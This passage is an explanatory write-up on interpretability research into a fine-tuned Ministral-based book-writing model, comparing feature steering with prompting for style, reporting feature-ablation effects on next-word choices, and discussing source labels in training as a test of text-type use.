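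In one example, the model continued a sentence about a moment when everything changed. With the bonus at full strength, the continuation became a screenplay in which a character's mother chokes on a glass of water. Its perplexity under the style model was about 6,827. When the researchers instead asked for the style of *Don Quixote* in the prompt, the perplexity was 172, so the text was much closer to the target style. The ordinary model's perplexity was also lower with the prompt, at 2.1 against 2.9. This is only one example, but it shows the risk of favouring certain words without regard to the rest of the text.

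Prompting can work better than steering even if a feature represents a style. A prompt can change many features at once and by different amounts at each token, while steering usually adds the same direction at every token. A prompt for legal prose might activate features for vocabulary, sentence structure and numbered clauses. Steering with only one of them would give an incomplete imitation, or an exaggerated one if the researcher increased its strength to compensate.

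### Features for recurring patterns in generated books

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* also tests whether the features it links to recurring writing behaviours affect the model's prediction of the next word. The model is a version of Mistral's open model Ministral 3 14B, trained further on about 6,000 public-domain books.

The researchers tested the features on pairs of possible next words. For a feature about conflict, the pair might be "conflict" and "peace". They measured the difference between the two scores,

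$$J = \ell(\text{conflict}) - \ell(\text{peace}),$$

and how much it fell when they removed the feature.

| Features | Tests | Average fall in $J$ | Share with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | 32 | 0.142 | 62% |
| Endings in which survival has a cost | 64 | 0.138 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny discoveries | 32 | 0.018 | 44% |
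| Explanatory prose about plot and character | 216 | 0.016 | 53% |

A fall of 0.847 divides the odds between the two words by about 2.3, so the conflict feature does affect the model's word choice. The features in the last row are the closest to a general way of writing. Removing them lowers the figure by only 0.016, which changes the odds by less than 2%, and the 53% share is about what chance would give. The evidence for this group is essentially correlational, because the features are active in a certain kind of prose but removing them hardly changes the model's choice among the tested words.

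The conflict result is also better evidence about subject matter than about style, because "conflict" and "peace" differ in topic. Pairs such as "shall" and "gonna" would test register more directly. The results may be too favourable, because the researchers kept only features that had already passed a test of this kind. They also discarded features that mainly responded to formatting, so the study can't show whether the model has features that control layout.

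### What source labels in training can show

Researchers can also test whether a model uses the text type by training it with a label in front of each document, such as the web addresses and format labels that Fan and colleagues used. They can then change a passage's label while keeping the passage the same. If the model's predictions change, it is using information about the source.

This doesn't show which feature carries the information. A label for a legal website could activate a feature for legal prose, several features for legal topics, and others for the site's page layout. Any of them could make "shall" more likely. The label also stays in the context, so later layers can still get information from it through attention after a researcher removes one of the features it activated.

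Combining the two methods could show how much of a label's effect depends on a particular feature. Suppose that replacing a forum's label with a legal publisher's raises the score of "shall" relative to "gonna" by 2. The researcher then repeats the comparison while holding a supposed legal feature at its value under the forum label. If the increase falls to 0.5, about three-quarters of the label's effect depends on that feature. If it stays near 2, the label affects the output some other way, even if the feature is active on every legal text in the corpus.
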